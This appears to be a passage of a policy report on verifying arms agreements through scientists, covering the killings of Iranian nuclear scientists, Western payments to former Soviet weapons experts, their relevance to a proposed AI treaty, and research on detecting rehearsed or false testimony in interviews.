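Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that Saddam Hussein had warned Iraqi scientists of serious consequences for them and their families if they revealed sensitive information to inspectors. He said they had to sign papers acknowledging that the penalty was death. Powell's word is not enough by itself, since he also repeated Curveball's false claims about laboratories in that speech, but other accounts are consistent with his claim. Khidir Hamza, who worked on Iraq's bomb programme before he defected, says in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that scientists lived under strict surveillance and could not travel, and that their families could not leave the country.

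A government that keeps a witness's family in the country may never need to make an explicit threat. Witnesses can work out the risk themselves, and they have reason to repeat the official account whether it is true or false. Inspectors therefore learn little when a frightened witness agrees with that account.

Iraqi scientists also had the example of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. He returned to Baghdad from Jordan in February 1996, about six months after defecting, because Saddam had promised to pardon him. Within days, armed members of his own clan killed him and several of his relatives. Talking to UNSCOM was only part of his offence, as he had also called for the overthrow of the government and taken two of Saddam's daughters abroad. Still, a chemist with no family ties to Saddam had little reason to expect better treatment.

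Iran has executed scientists for allegedly passing on secrets. Ynet's *‘Dead men walking’* reports that after the June 2025 war Iran hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist accused of giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether he was guilty. In an earlier case, a man who had confessed to helping kill nuclear scientists was later cleared and said interrogators had tortured him into confessing. A scientist deciding whether to speak frankly to a foreign inspector has to consider that prosecutors might call the conversation espionage.

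A government with this much control over its experts gives up relatively little by agreeing to interviews, because it can be fairly confident of what they will say. It has less control over attacks from outside.

### Killings by outsiders

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins in Tehran killed four Iranians with links to the nuclear programme: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan. On the day Shahriari died, another bomb wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months later. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA had wanted to interview, died in an ambush in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United States denied involvement, and Israel generally neither confirmed nor denied it.

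In June 2025 Israel openly killed Iranian nuclear scientists, many of them in their homes on the first night of the war. The Israeli military listed eleven. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* found eight more names in Iranian media. *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025) reports that Iran's consul general in India gave a total of 16, and *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025) gives a total of more than 30.

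| Origin of the count | Killed in June 2025 | Who is included | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Israeli military | 11 | "Senior scientists" in the nuclear project | Institute for Science and International Security |
| Iranian consul general | 16 | Scientists and researchers associated with the nuclear programme | Singh |
| Israeli list plus Iranian media | 19 | The 11 and eight others | Institute for Science and International Security |
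| The Telegraph | More than 30 | Iranian researchers | Swan and Nuki |

The totals differ partly because they cover different people. The Institute could not link any of its eight additional victims to the weapons programme. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another was an AI expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties, according to Jewish World Review's *Operation Narnia details*. On the last day of the war, a strike on his father's house killed the scientist Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber and eleven members of his family.

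The killings resumed in 2026. Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) quotes Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu announcing two more deaths that March. It also lists Seddighi Saber among those killed "in recent months", although he had died the previous June, so anyone adding up press reports could easily count him twice.

In autumn 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, David Kay of the Iraq Survey Group said that attackers had shot one Iraqi scientist dead soon after he met a member of the group, and had badly wounded another. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, since gunmen killed many Iraqi academics in those years. Most of them had never worked on weapons, and the motives included sectarian hatred and ransom.

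Killings can also destroy evidence that inspectors need. The eleven men on the Israeli list had an average age of 60, and the Institute identified nine of them as veterans of the AMAD Plan, the weapons programme that Iran halted in 2003. At least two, Abbasi and Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, attended meetings in late summer 2003 on how to continue parts of the work in secret. According to minutes from the archive that Israel took in 2018, Shahriari defined "overt" activities as ones that the participants could explain as part of something else, "so that we would have an excuse for them". Shahriari, Abbasi and Tehranchi, who have all since been killed, were among the people best able to tell inspectors which later explanations were excuses.

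The surviving scientists have become harder to track. Iran International, citing The Telegraph, reports that Iran has moved most of them out of their homes and replaced those who taught at universities with people unconnected to the nuclear programme. Before the war, a physicist's sudden disappearance from his department might have suggested that he had joined a secret project, but now it may only mean that he is hiding from air strikes.

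Suspicion has also spread to other fields and countries. After the Iranian AI researcher Ali Ehsanian died in Nice in June 2026, the Iranian channel PressTV accused Israel of "scientific decapitation" (Ben Ari, 2026, *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*). The circumstances of his death were not public, so the accusation shows what Iranian officials fear but is little evidence of how he died.

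### Did inspectors expose the names?

Since at least 2011, Iran has accused the IAEA of exposing its scientists. That November, Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the head of the IAEA that naming scientists in the agency's latest report had made them targets. Kreider and Momtaz (2011), in *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*, point out that the report named one scientist and alluded to researchers at three universities without naming them. Alimohammadi, Shahriari and Rezaeinejad died before the report came out, so it could not have led to their deaths. The scientist it named, Fakhrizadeh, died nine years later.

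United Nations sanctions had publicly identified some people earlier. The UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025) names 43 individuals, including Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi, both added in March 2007. Abbasi's entry describes him as working closely with Fakhrizadeh. Anyone choosing targets could have used this information, and a bomber attacked Abbasi less than four years after he was listed.

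But being on the Security Council's list can't explain most of the killings. None of the four men killed between 2010 and 2012 appears on it. Their names probably weren't removed after they died, because the September 2025 version still included Fakhrizadeh and other people who had been dead for years. Of the eleven scientists on the Israeli military's list, only Abbasi was on the Security Council's.

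Iran's more serious charge is that the IAEA secretly leaked names. After Ahmadi-Roshan's death in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the scientist had recently met IAEA inspectors, and that this indicated a possible leak. Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012) quotes the agency's reply: "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he met inspectors who did not learn or record who he was. An attendance record from the meeting might have settled the matter.

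Even if the meeting took place, it would be weak evidence of a leak. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants, where they were likely to meet senior staff, who were also obvious targets. If two-thirds of these staff met an inspector in a typical year, then about two-thirds of the victims among them would have met one recently, without any inspector leaking a name. To find evidence of a leak, investigators would have to compare the attack rate for staff who met inspectors with the rate for equally important staff who did not. Iran has offered no such comparison, and Fakhrizadeh was killed even though he had been kept away from inspectors.

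Abbasi (2012), in *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi*, used the same reasoning about sabotage when he addressed the IAEA's member states that September. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August, and that an inspector asked for an unannounced visit early the next morning. He suggested that terrorists and saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency, but the inspector may already have planned the visit.

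Abbasi also made a better argument, which doesn't depend on a leak. The IAEA regularly published how many centrifuges Iran was running and how much uranium they had enriched, so saboteurs could read the next report to find out how much damage they had done. Abbasi had asked the agency to stop publishing such details, but its next report contained more of them. The IAEA could reduce this risk by giving some figures only to member states, though Iran suspects some of those states of sabotage.

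Iran renewed the accusation just before the June 2025 war. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source* reports that on 10 June the Fars news agency, citing an Iranian intelligence source, claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. But Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes the documents Iran released as mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency, and The Jerusalem Post found that some were publicly available records. After the war, Iran's consul general in India accused IAEA staff of leaking the scientists' addresses.

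The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said accusations that his agency had helped Israel were "lies". He argued that the nuclear sites Israel attacked were already well known (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). That is a reasonable response about Fordow, but it doesn't answer the charge about scientists' names and home addresses.

Israel had other ways of finding the scientists. L'Orient Today, summarising The Washington Post, says that Israeli intelligence compiled a list of the 100 most prominent nuclear scientists and reduced it to about a dozen targets. The Post describes dossiers on each man's work, movements and home that drew on "decades of espionage". Israel Hayom's *Iranian dissidents trained by Israel neutralized Tehran's air defenses* (2025) cites a ProPublica investigation into the long-term surveillance of 11 scientists, including their daily routines. Israel also had the stolen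 archive, which included minutes recording who said what. Ten of the eleven men on its military's list held university posts, so their names and specialities were hardly secret.

None of this rules out a leak from the IAEA, but Israel didn't need one. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA acknowledges that inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing the interior of the Fordow plant to Vienna after an inspection in May 2025. They returned the pages within two weeks. Iran barred the two inspectors responsible, but the agency maintained that they had not breached confidentiality. The incident doesn't support the claim about names, but it shows how easily papers can leave a site by mistake.

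### What a government loses when a scientist defects

When inspectors interview a scientist in his own country, the government usually learns whom they met and often what they asked, but when a scientist defects, it has to guess what he has revealed. That uncertainty helped push Iraq into its disclosures about its biological weapons programme after Kamel defected. Hamza argued that Iraq feared losing scientists more than equipment because it could replace any building or machine that inspectors exposed, and that removing the people who could rebuild the programmes was "the real disarmament". As a defector, he had an interest in stressing how much defectors mattered, but a government that agreed with him would have good reason to refuse interviews abroad.

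The Iranian nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri may have defected in 2009, when he vanished during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. He reappeared a year later in contradictory videos. Snopes (2016) cites the journalist David Sanger's account that the CIA produced one in which Amiri said he was free and studying for a degree. According to Sanger, Amiri was privately telling his handlers that defecting had been a mistake and that he wanted to see his son.

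Amiri flew home in July 2010. His son met him at the airport and officials hailed him as a hero, but Iran then secretly detained, tried and convicted him, according to The Jordan Times' *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery* (2016). Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist (UPDATE)* (2016) dates his execution to 3 August 2016. His mother said he had not had a fair trial.

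It is still unclear how much he told the Americans. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2016) recalls earlier reports that he had given the CIA crucial information, and quotes an Iranian spokesman who said the scientist had access to top secret material. American officials had reason to advertise a success, and Iranian officials had to justify a death sentence. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) notes that nobody has established whether he returned willingly or because of threats to his family.

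A government worried about defection can keep its experts and their families at home, as some states now do with AI researchers. It may then accept interviews on its own territory but refuse those abroad. But keeping families at home also leaves them within reach of anyone who wants to punish the witness.

### Have protections worked?

The simplest protection an inspectorate can offer scientists is to keep its list of their names confidential. There is no public proof that the IAEA has ever leaked the name of a scientist who was later killed, so its confidentiality may have held. But confidentiality did little for people whom Israeli intelligence had already identified. The agency also can't prove that its files have never leaked, and a suspicious government may want more than a promise of confidentiality.

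In June 2025 all 221 members of Iran's parliament who were present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to Shafaq News' *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation* (2025). One condition for resuming cooperation is a full guarantee of security for the country's nuclear scientists and facilities. The IAEA can protect its own records, but it cannot give this guarantee because it has no power to stop an air strike.

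A state could keep names out of the files by listing each employee by code number, role and dates of service, so that inspectors would learn a person's identity only when they met. There is little evidence on whether this would protect weapons scientists. In a small field, a speciality and a workplace may identify someone as surely as a name. Inspectors would also be unable to compare names, as Blix did to test Iraq's list. An inspectorate could compare names itself if it held a tightly controlled key to the numbers, but that key would be a list of names that could leak.

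Physical protection by the state has a mixed record. Abbasi said in 2012 that Iranian security services had arrested people who were targeting other specialists, including some who had negotiated with the IAEA. Fakhrizadeh had bodyguards when he was killed. Abbasi survived the 2010 bombing, but an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025.

Asylum has protected some of those who stayed abroad, including Hamza, who could describe Iraq's weapons programme on American television. Kamel and Amiri both reached safety but later went home. Amiri had left his son behind, so a visa for the boy might have kept him in the United States. Kamel returned even though his wife and children were with him in Jordan. Offering asylum to the family removes one strong reason to return, but a witness also needs work, some standing and a tolerable life for years after the inspectors no longer need him.

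## Paying and tracking former Soviet weapons scientists

Redirection means paying or employing former weapons scientists to do civilian work. Western governments tried it on a large scale after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. They did so to keep weapons skills away from countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, rather than to check whether Russia kept to an agreement. But the payments also gave them years of regular contact with thousands of weapons experts.

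### Unpaid experts in closed cities

The Soviet Union built its nuclear weapons in closed cities that appeared on no map and that residents needed official permission to leave. In their introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal explain that higher pay, free housing and better food drew top graduates there. After 1991 these advantages almost disappeared, and nuclear experts went months or longer without pay.

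In 1992 a large group of missile experts from the city of Miass tried to fly from Moscow to Pyongyang, but the authorities took them off the plane at the last minute. Some of the group had apparently already visited North Korea to look at living and working conditions.

Nobody knew how many people might follow them. Officials later estimated that the Soviet Union employed 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when it collapsed, plus thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

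### How the science centres paid people

US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in February 1992, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed its founding agreement that November. The agreement took effect provisionally in March 1994, without ratification by Russia's parliament, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. A sister organisation, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), started funding projects in 1995.

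The GAO, which audits American government programmes for Congress, examined both centres in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Scientists sent a proposal for a civilian project, such as developing a cancer drug, through their institute to their own government. That government had to approve the project and certify that the team's senior members had weapons expertise. American officials then reviewed the science and checked whether the work could help a weapons programme. They rejected a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They usually rejected teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons scientists.

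The centres paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. A senior scientist would therefore have earned about $1,000 for fifty days' work. Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist, found that more than 62 per cent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, or $600 a year.

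### What funders learned about the scientists

The centres' staff had contact with a typical project team about once a week, because scientists came to them to order equipment, arrange travel or hand in reports. At least once during each project, specialists and accountants spent a day at the institute. They compared timesheets with financial reports, looked at results and questioned individual scientists in confidence. GAO auditors watched some of these interviews at an institute in Ukraine.

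The scientists had good reasons to cooperate with these interviews. The centres paid them only after checking the paperwork, most of their staff were Russian or Ukrainian themselves, and the questions concerned civilian work that the scientists' governments had approved. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would have answered questions about secret work.

The checks caught small frauds and errors. The most serious violation officials at the Ukrainian centre could recall was a scientist charging for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. But institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and staff could see only the records of the projects they were funding.

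They also had no right to ask what a scientist did for the rest of the year. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, nearly half worked 50 days or fewer, and only 207 worked 200 days or more. The agreements did not stop the scientists from spending their other days on their institutes' own research, which in Russia could include work on nuclear weapons. The State Department, which ran the American side of the programme, replied that tracking people when they were not working for the centres would be impractical.

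The host governments also controlled which scientists took part. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence had never submitted a proposal, so the programme gave the Americans no access to their senior staff. Russia's intentions for its inherited biological weapons capability were unclear, and these institutes were among those the funders most needed to know about.

### Who received the money

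By the end of 2000, the United States had paid about 9,700 senior scientists through the two centres. GAO calculated that this could be from 12 to 32 per cent of the target group, because estimates of the group's size varied widely. The State Department thought all the donors together had reached about half of the group, but it based this on anecdotal evidence.

These figures also depended on governments certifying the right people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) tested that assumption on a related programme, the US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which sent some of its payments through the two centres. The auditors found complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these, 3,472, or 54 per cent, had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction on their payment forms. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million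 paid to individuals. Birth dates were harder to dispute, and 972 participants had been born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

The 54 per cent figure is less certain because participants described their own backgrounds. Some may have hidden weapons work. When Pentagon auditors reported that 90 per cent of the people on one project had no weapons experience, officials at the American laboratory in charge said the scientists had been instructed not to discuss such work. But the project leader and others had declared weapons backgrounds on their payment forms, which undermines that explanation. Participants may also have overstated their weapons experience, since it helped a team to qualify.

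Neither the Energy Department nor the centres could settle such disputes. The Russian government refused to supply résumés, and ISTC officials said they relied on the institutes to certify participants. Project staff also changed after approval. One proposal listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152, and the auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the added staff.

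The auditors chose projects by judgement rather than at random, so their percentages may not hold for the whole programme. The percentages also do not cover the science centres' own grants. But the audit shows how easily an administrator can count payments to scientists without knowing how many of the recipients could build a weapon.

Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which the GAO considered contrary to the programme's purpose. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory that took part, disagreed, arguing that older scientists can pass on their weapons expertise to younger ones. This argument has some merit, but it would justify paying each new generation of scientists indefinitely.

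The Energy Department extended the programme to Iraq and Libya in 2004. By May 2007, 97 per cent of its spending on the Libyan projects had gone on management and oversight at its own laboratories.

### What scientists said they would do

Tikhonov surveyed experts in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises, including one in Votkinsk, where American inspectors were watching the missile factory's gate. In the nuclear cities, 58 per cent had taken second jobs and 14 per cent said they would like to work outside Russia. One respondent there did not care where the money came from, saying "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing". Among the missile experts, 25 per cent wanted to emigrate, and 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex.

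These answers show how unhappy the experts were but give little indication of where they would have gone, since another country's military complex could mean France's as well as North Korea's.

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes and asked about particular countries. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Deborah Ball gave in December 2004, gives the share as 21 per cent and lists the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. The 21 per cent figure matches Tikhonov's for missile experts, but the questions were different.

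Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. Among grant recipients, 12 per cent were willing to move to one of the four countries, compared with 25 per cent of the others. (Because the two groups were equal in size, these figures would average 18.5 per cent rather than 21, so the researchers must have calculated them on different bases.) Ball concluded that "the programs work".

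With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the grants may not have caused it. Recipients had found Western partners and passed a scientific review, so they may have had better prospects and less reason to leave even before they were paid. A single survey can't show what they would have said before the grants. They may also have been more careful than non-recipients about telling American researchers that they would work for Iran.

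The survey partly answers this objection. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, so success at winning grants doesn't explain the whole gap. Unsuccessful applicants would be a better comparison group, since they too had sought Western money, but there were only about 70, and the lecture combined them with people who had never applied.

A bigger problem is that the survey missed the bomb designers at Russia's atomic energy ministry, which would not let the researchers into its institutes. They instead surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could relate to weapons. Those who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the rest, which is somewhat reassuring. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the study, and Ball worked at Livermore, so both had an interest in a favourable result.

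### Who actually left

Pikayev and Wolfsthal wrote in 2001 that the Miass group was the only large group known to have tried to leave, and that no concrete evidence had emerged of others, even individuals, doing so. There were unconfirmed reports that three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban.

The foreign explosives specialist whom the IAEA later interviewed was in Iran at the time. Press reports in 2011 identified him as a veteran of the Soviet weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, one of the cities in Tikhonov's survey. Whatever he did in Iran, the absence of known departures in 2001 was poor evidence that nobody had left.

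Experts could also pass on what they knew without leaving, which a count of departing scientists would miss. Pikayev and Wolfsthal mention computers, fax machines and telephones. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learn weapons-related skills at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

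Even so, far fewer people seem to have left than the surveys might suggest. Twenty-one per cent of just 30,000 senior scientists would have been 6,300 people willing to work in the four countries. But a scientist who said yes in a survey still needed an invitation, a way out of the country and often a family willing to come. Russia's own controls may also explain much of the difference, since the authorities stopped the Miass group at the airport before the ISTC had paid anyone.

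The number of grants does not measure how many departures they prevented, because most recipients would have stayed home anyway. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of the 9,700 scientists on American-funded projects would otherwise have gone to work on a foreign weapons programme, the grants could have prevented at most about ten departures. Ten experienced weapon designers could have mattered a great deal to a country such as Iran, but no audit or survey would reliably detect their decision to stay.

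### Since Russia's withdrawal

Russia needed the money less as its economy recovered. In July 2007 a senior official at its atomic energy agency told the GAO that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant and that Russian scientists no longer posed a risk. On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the ISTC, without giving a reason. By then the centre had allocated $836 million, according to Arms Control Wonk. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* links the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence.

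The ISTC's Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the organization moved to Kazakhstan. ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* says the documents on its Russian work went to two archives in Russia, one of them the state archive for scientific and technical papers. If those documents included notes from the confidential interviews, the scientists' own government may now be able to read them.

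The Ukrainian centre still works from Kyiv. In September 2025 its board approved $16.2 million for that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*. Four months later a memorandum from President Donald Trump, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), ordered the United States to withdraw from the centre. The memorandum does not list the ISTC. The European Union still funds the Ukrainian centre, whose recent work includes training medical staff for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies.

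In 2022, Russia accused the Ukrainian centre of distributing grants for American biological weapons research. The centre's board rejected the accusation as disinformation. Foreign payments to weapons scientists are easy to portray as sinister, even when the scientists' own government has approved every project.

### Redirecting AI researchers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban research leading towards AI far more capable than humans. If Anyone Builds It published a web version of the draft's provisions for checking this ban, *Article IX*, which would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. The notes to the article refer to the ISTC.

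The ISTC could offer a senior scientist $22 a day, which was about five times the average Russian wage. Leading AI companies already pay researchers many times the average wage. To use made-up figures, a redirection programme that paid 1,000 of them $1 million a year each would spend more in one year than the ISTC had allocated by 2010. Rich governments could afford that, but they might not need to, because the draft treaty would leave existing AI applications legal and many researchers could find well-paid work on those. Money would also do little to deter someone who wanted to continue banned research out of curiosity or ambition.

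The AI case may be easier because fewer people are involved. The draft's notes quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who put the number of people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model at "sub-150". A programme could identify everyone in a group that small, whereas the science centres never knew how large their target group was. But if a few dozen people are enough for a secret project, reaching a third or even nine-tenths of the group would offer little protection.

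AI researchers are also harder to keep in one place than the residents of a closed city. An AI researcher can advise a distant team from a laptop, whereas a missile engineer needed a factory or test site to be much use to a foreign government. The distant team would still need a large supply of chips.

The comparison with an AI agreement is weakest on the home government's motives. Russia had its own reasons to stop its experts from working for other countries, so it could approve the grants while its nuclear weapons research continued. Verifying an AI agreement would also require finding out whether the home government was running banned projects itself. If that government could choose who joined the programme, as Russia did, it could leave out the people working on its secret projects.

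## Experiments on detecting false and rehearsed testimony

A government that decides which of its experts outsiders may meet can also rehearse their answers with them. To measure how often listeners notice a lie, psychologists typically assign some volunteers to tell the truth about something they did or think and others to lie about it. A separate group then judges whether each statement is true. Half of the statements are usually lies, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

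### Judging without help

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 strangers were lying. The judges had no training or aids. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

Choosing better judges would probably not help much. According to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), people hardly differ in their ability to spot lies, and accuracy changes little from one setting to another. Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to look deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, so an honest scientist whose answers could bring sanctions on her country may look deceptive too.

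Behaviour is weak evidence of lying. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 kinds of behaviour relate to lying. Liars were on average less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less convincing, but many behaviours had little or no connection with lying. Few deception researchers still think that averted eyes indicate lying, although Levine (2018) points out that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervously.

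Even the weak cues may be weaker than they seem, because journals are more likely to publish a small study with a striking result than one that found no effect. Simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that this bias and small samples may have greatly inflated many published effects. In the experiment in *I Told You So!*, people who knew the valid cues were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies.

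### Holding back evidence

Some interviewers try to make liars contradict what the interviewer already knows. In a method called the strategic use of evidence, they say nothing about their evidence until the witness has committed to an account. Inspectors who held an invoice for a special furnace, signed by an engineer, could proceed like this:

1. They ask the engineer to describe his work in the year of the purchase, without mentioning the furnace.
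2. They ask narrower questions, such as who ordered equipment and whether the team heated metals. These give an innocent engineer a chance to mention the furnace. They also rule out excuses that a guilty one might invent later, for instance that a colleague had used his name.
3. They show him the invoice and ask him to explain it.

An engineer who is hiding the furnace will probably fail to mention it or deny having it, which contradicts the invoice. If he had seen the invoice first, he could have made his story fit it. Interviewers can also reveal their evidence gradually, starting with the vaguest piece. UNSCOM used a similar tactic in Iraq.

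*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports four meta-analyses covering 52 studies and about 4,370 participants, and compares four kinds of consistency. It measures the gap between liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations (*g*). The table's last column converts each gap into the share of people the best cut-off would classify correctly, assuming equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers and bell-shaped scores with the same spread.

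| What the researchers compared | Gap (*g*) | Implied accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parts of a single statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05 | 51% |
| Separate statements by members of a group | 0.39 (inconclusive) | 58% |
| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

Only comparing testimony with independent evidence separates liars from truth-tellers well, and it works best when interviewers disclose the evidence late or gradually. In *A meta‐analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, Oleszkiewicz (2021) reached the same conclusion about timing but warned that small studies may have exaggerated some of the effects.

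Training in the method also seems to help people detect lies. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) cites a finding that police trainees who had learned it detected lies with 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.1 per cent for untrained ones. These percentages are consistent with groups of 41. If the groups were that size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to nearly 50 percentage points.

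*Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* (2024) reports an experiment in which late disclosure again produced more contradictions than early disclosure, but did not lead suspects to give interviewers more new information. Inspectors need to gather information as well as detect lies, and late disclosure may do little to help them gather it. For example, it might help them prove that an engineer lied about a furnace without helping them find the furnace.

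The evidence used to test a witness must also be correct. Experimenters create it themselves, so they know that it is genuine. Inspectors may be relying on a forged document or a defector's invention, and an honest witness who contradicts it will look like a liar. Surprise is also hard to repeat if a minder is in the room, because he can tell the next witness what evidence the inspectors have.

### Asking what the team did not rehearse

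Colleagues who agree on a false story have to guess what the interviewer will ask. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested this with pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had, and the others were lying. Interviewers questioned each person alone, starting with predictable questions about what the two had done. They then asked where the pair had sat in relation to the front door and how long the food had taken to arrive, and had each person draw the layout of the restaurant.

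The liars' answers matched each other less well than the truth-tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing those answers, the researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of people correctly, and comparing drawings worked best. Truth-tellers could answer from memory, while each liar had to invent a restaurant without knowing what the other liar was inventing.

Later results have been less encouraging. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) describes a meta-analysis of methods meant to make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions. It found that these methods were 71 per cent accurate, against 56 per cent for standard interviews. Critics objected that the 71 per cent combined results from statistical formulas applied to coded transcripts, which classified 78 per cent of people correctly,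 with results from human judges, who managed only 62 per cent. A formula can look more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the transcripts they used to build it.

Parkhouse and Ormerod then tested whether unexpected questions could help interviewers during the interview itself. Half of their 120 student participants crossed the campus to collect box files from a remote building, and the other half read the instructions and pretended to have gone. Ten doctoral students conducted 12 interviews each, using one of three fixed sets of questions: predictable questions, questions about how the person had planned the task, or questions about places and times.

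The unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance. Other people who read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, especially when they were about places and times. An interviewer has to listen, think of the next question and keep the conversation going, which may leave little attention for judging the answers. Inspectors would therefore do better to record the interview and let colleagues analyse it later, provided the inspected state doesn't get the recording.

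Unexpected questions also failed to expose lies about plans in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*. An interviewer stopped volunteers who were about to install either a virus or a harmless presentation program on a network computer. Those with the virus told a cover story. Neither human coders nor software found any difference in plausibility or detail between the two groups' answers.

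The theory behind these methods is also disputed. Neequaye, in *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, examines seven reasons for thinking that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and argues that nobody knows how sound they are. Neequaye (2025), in *Reproducibility in lie detection research*, adds that researchers have a lot of freedom in how they code statements, so they can find differences that don't exist.

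### Comparing colleagues and repeating interviews

The group studies in the meta-analysis do not settle whether liars contradict one another more than honest colleagues do. Liars can agree on a story beforehand, while honest people notice and remember different things. In an experiment on alibis, lying pairs gave considerably more consistent statements than honest pairs. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide to evaluating accounts, explains that ordinary memory produces inconsistencies without any intent to deceive.

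The restaurant experiment suggests that comparing accounts helps mainly with details the group had no reason to rehearse. Four engineers could have rehearsed a project's start date, so it is weak evidence of honesty if they all give the same date in the same words. If they independently draw the same arrangement of machines in a room, that is better evidence that they worked there.

Researchers have studied separate interviews much more than joint ones. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, researchers questioned the members individually in every group study that used consistency as a cue. The inspector who questioned two feuding Iraqi teams together had no comparable experiments on joint interviews to guide him.

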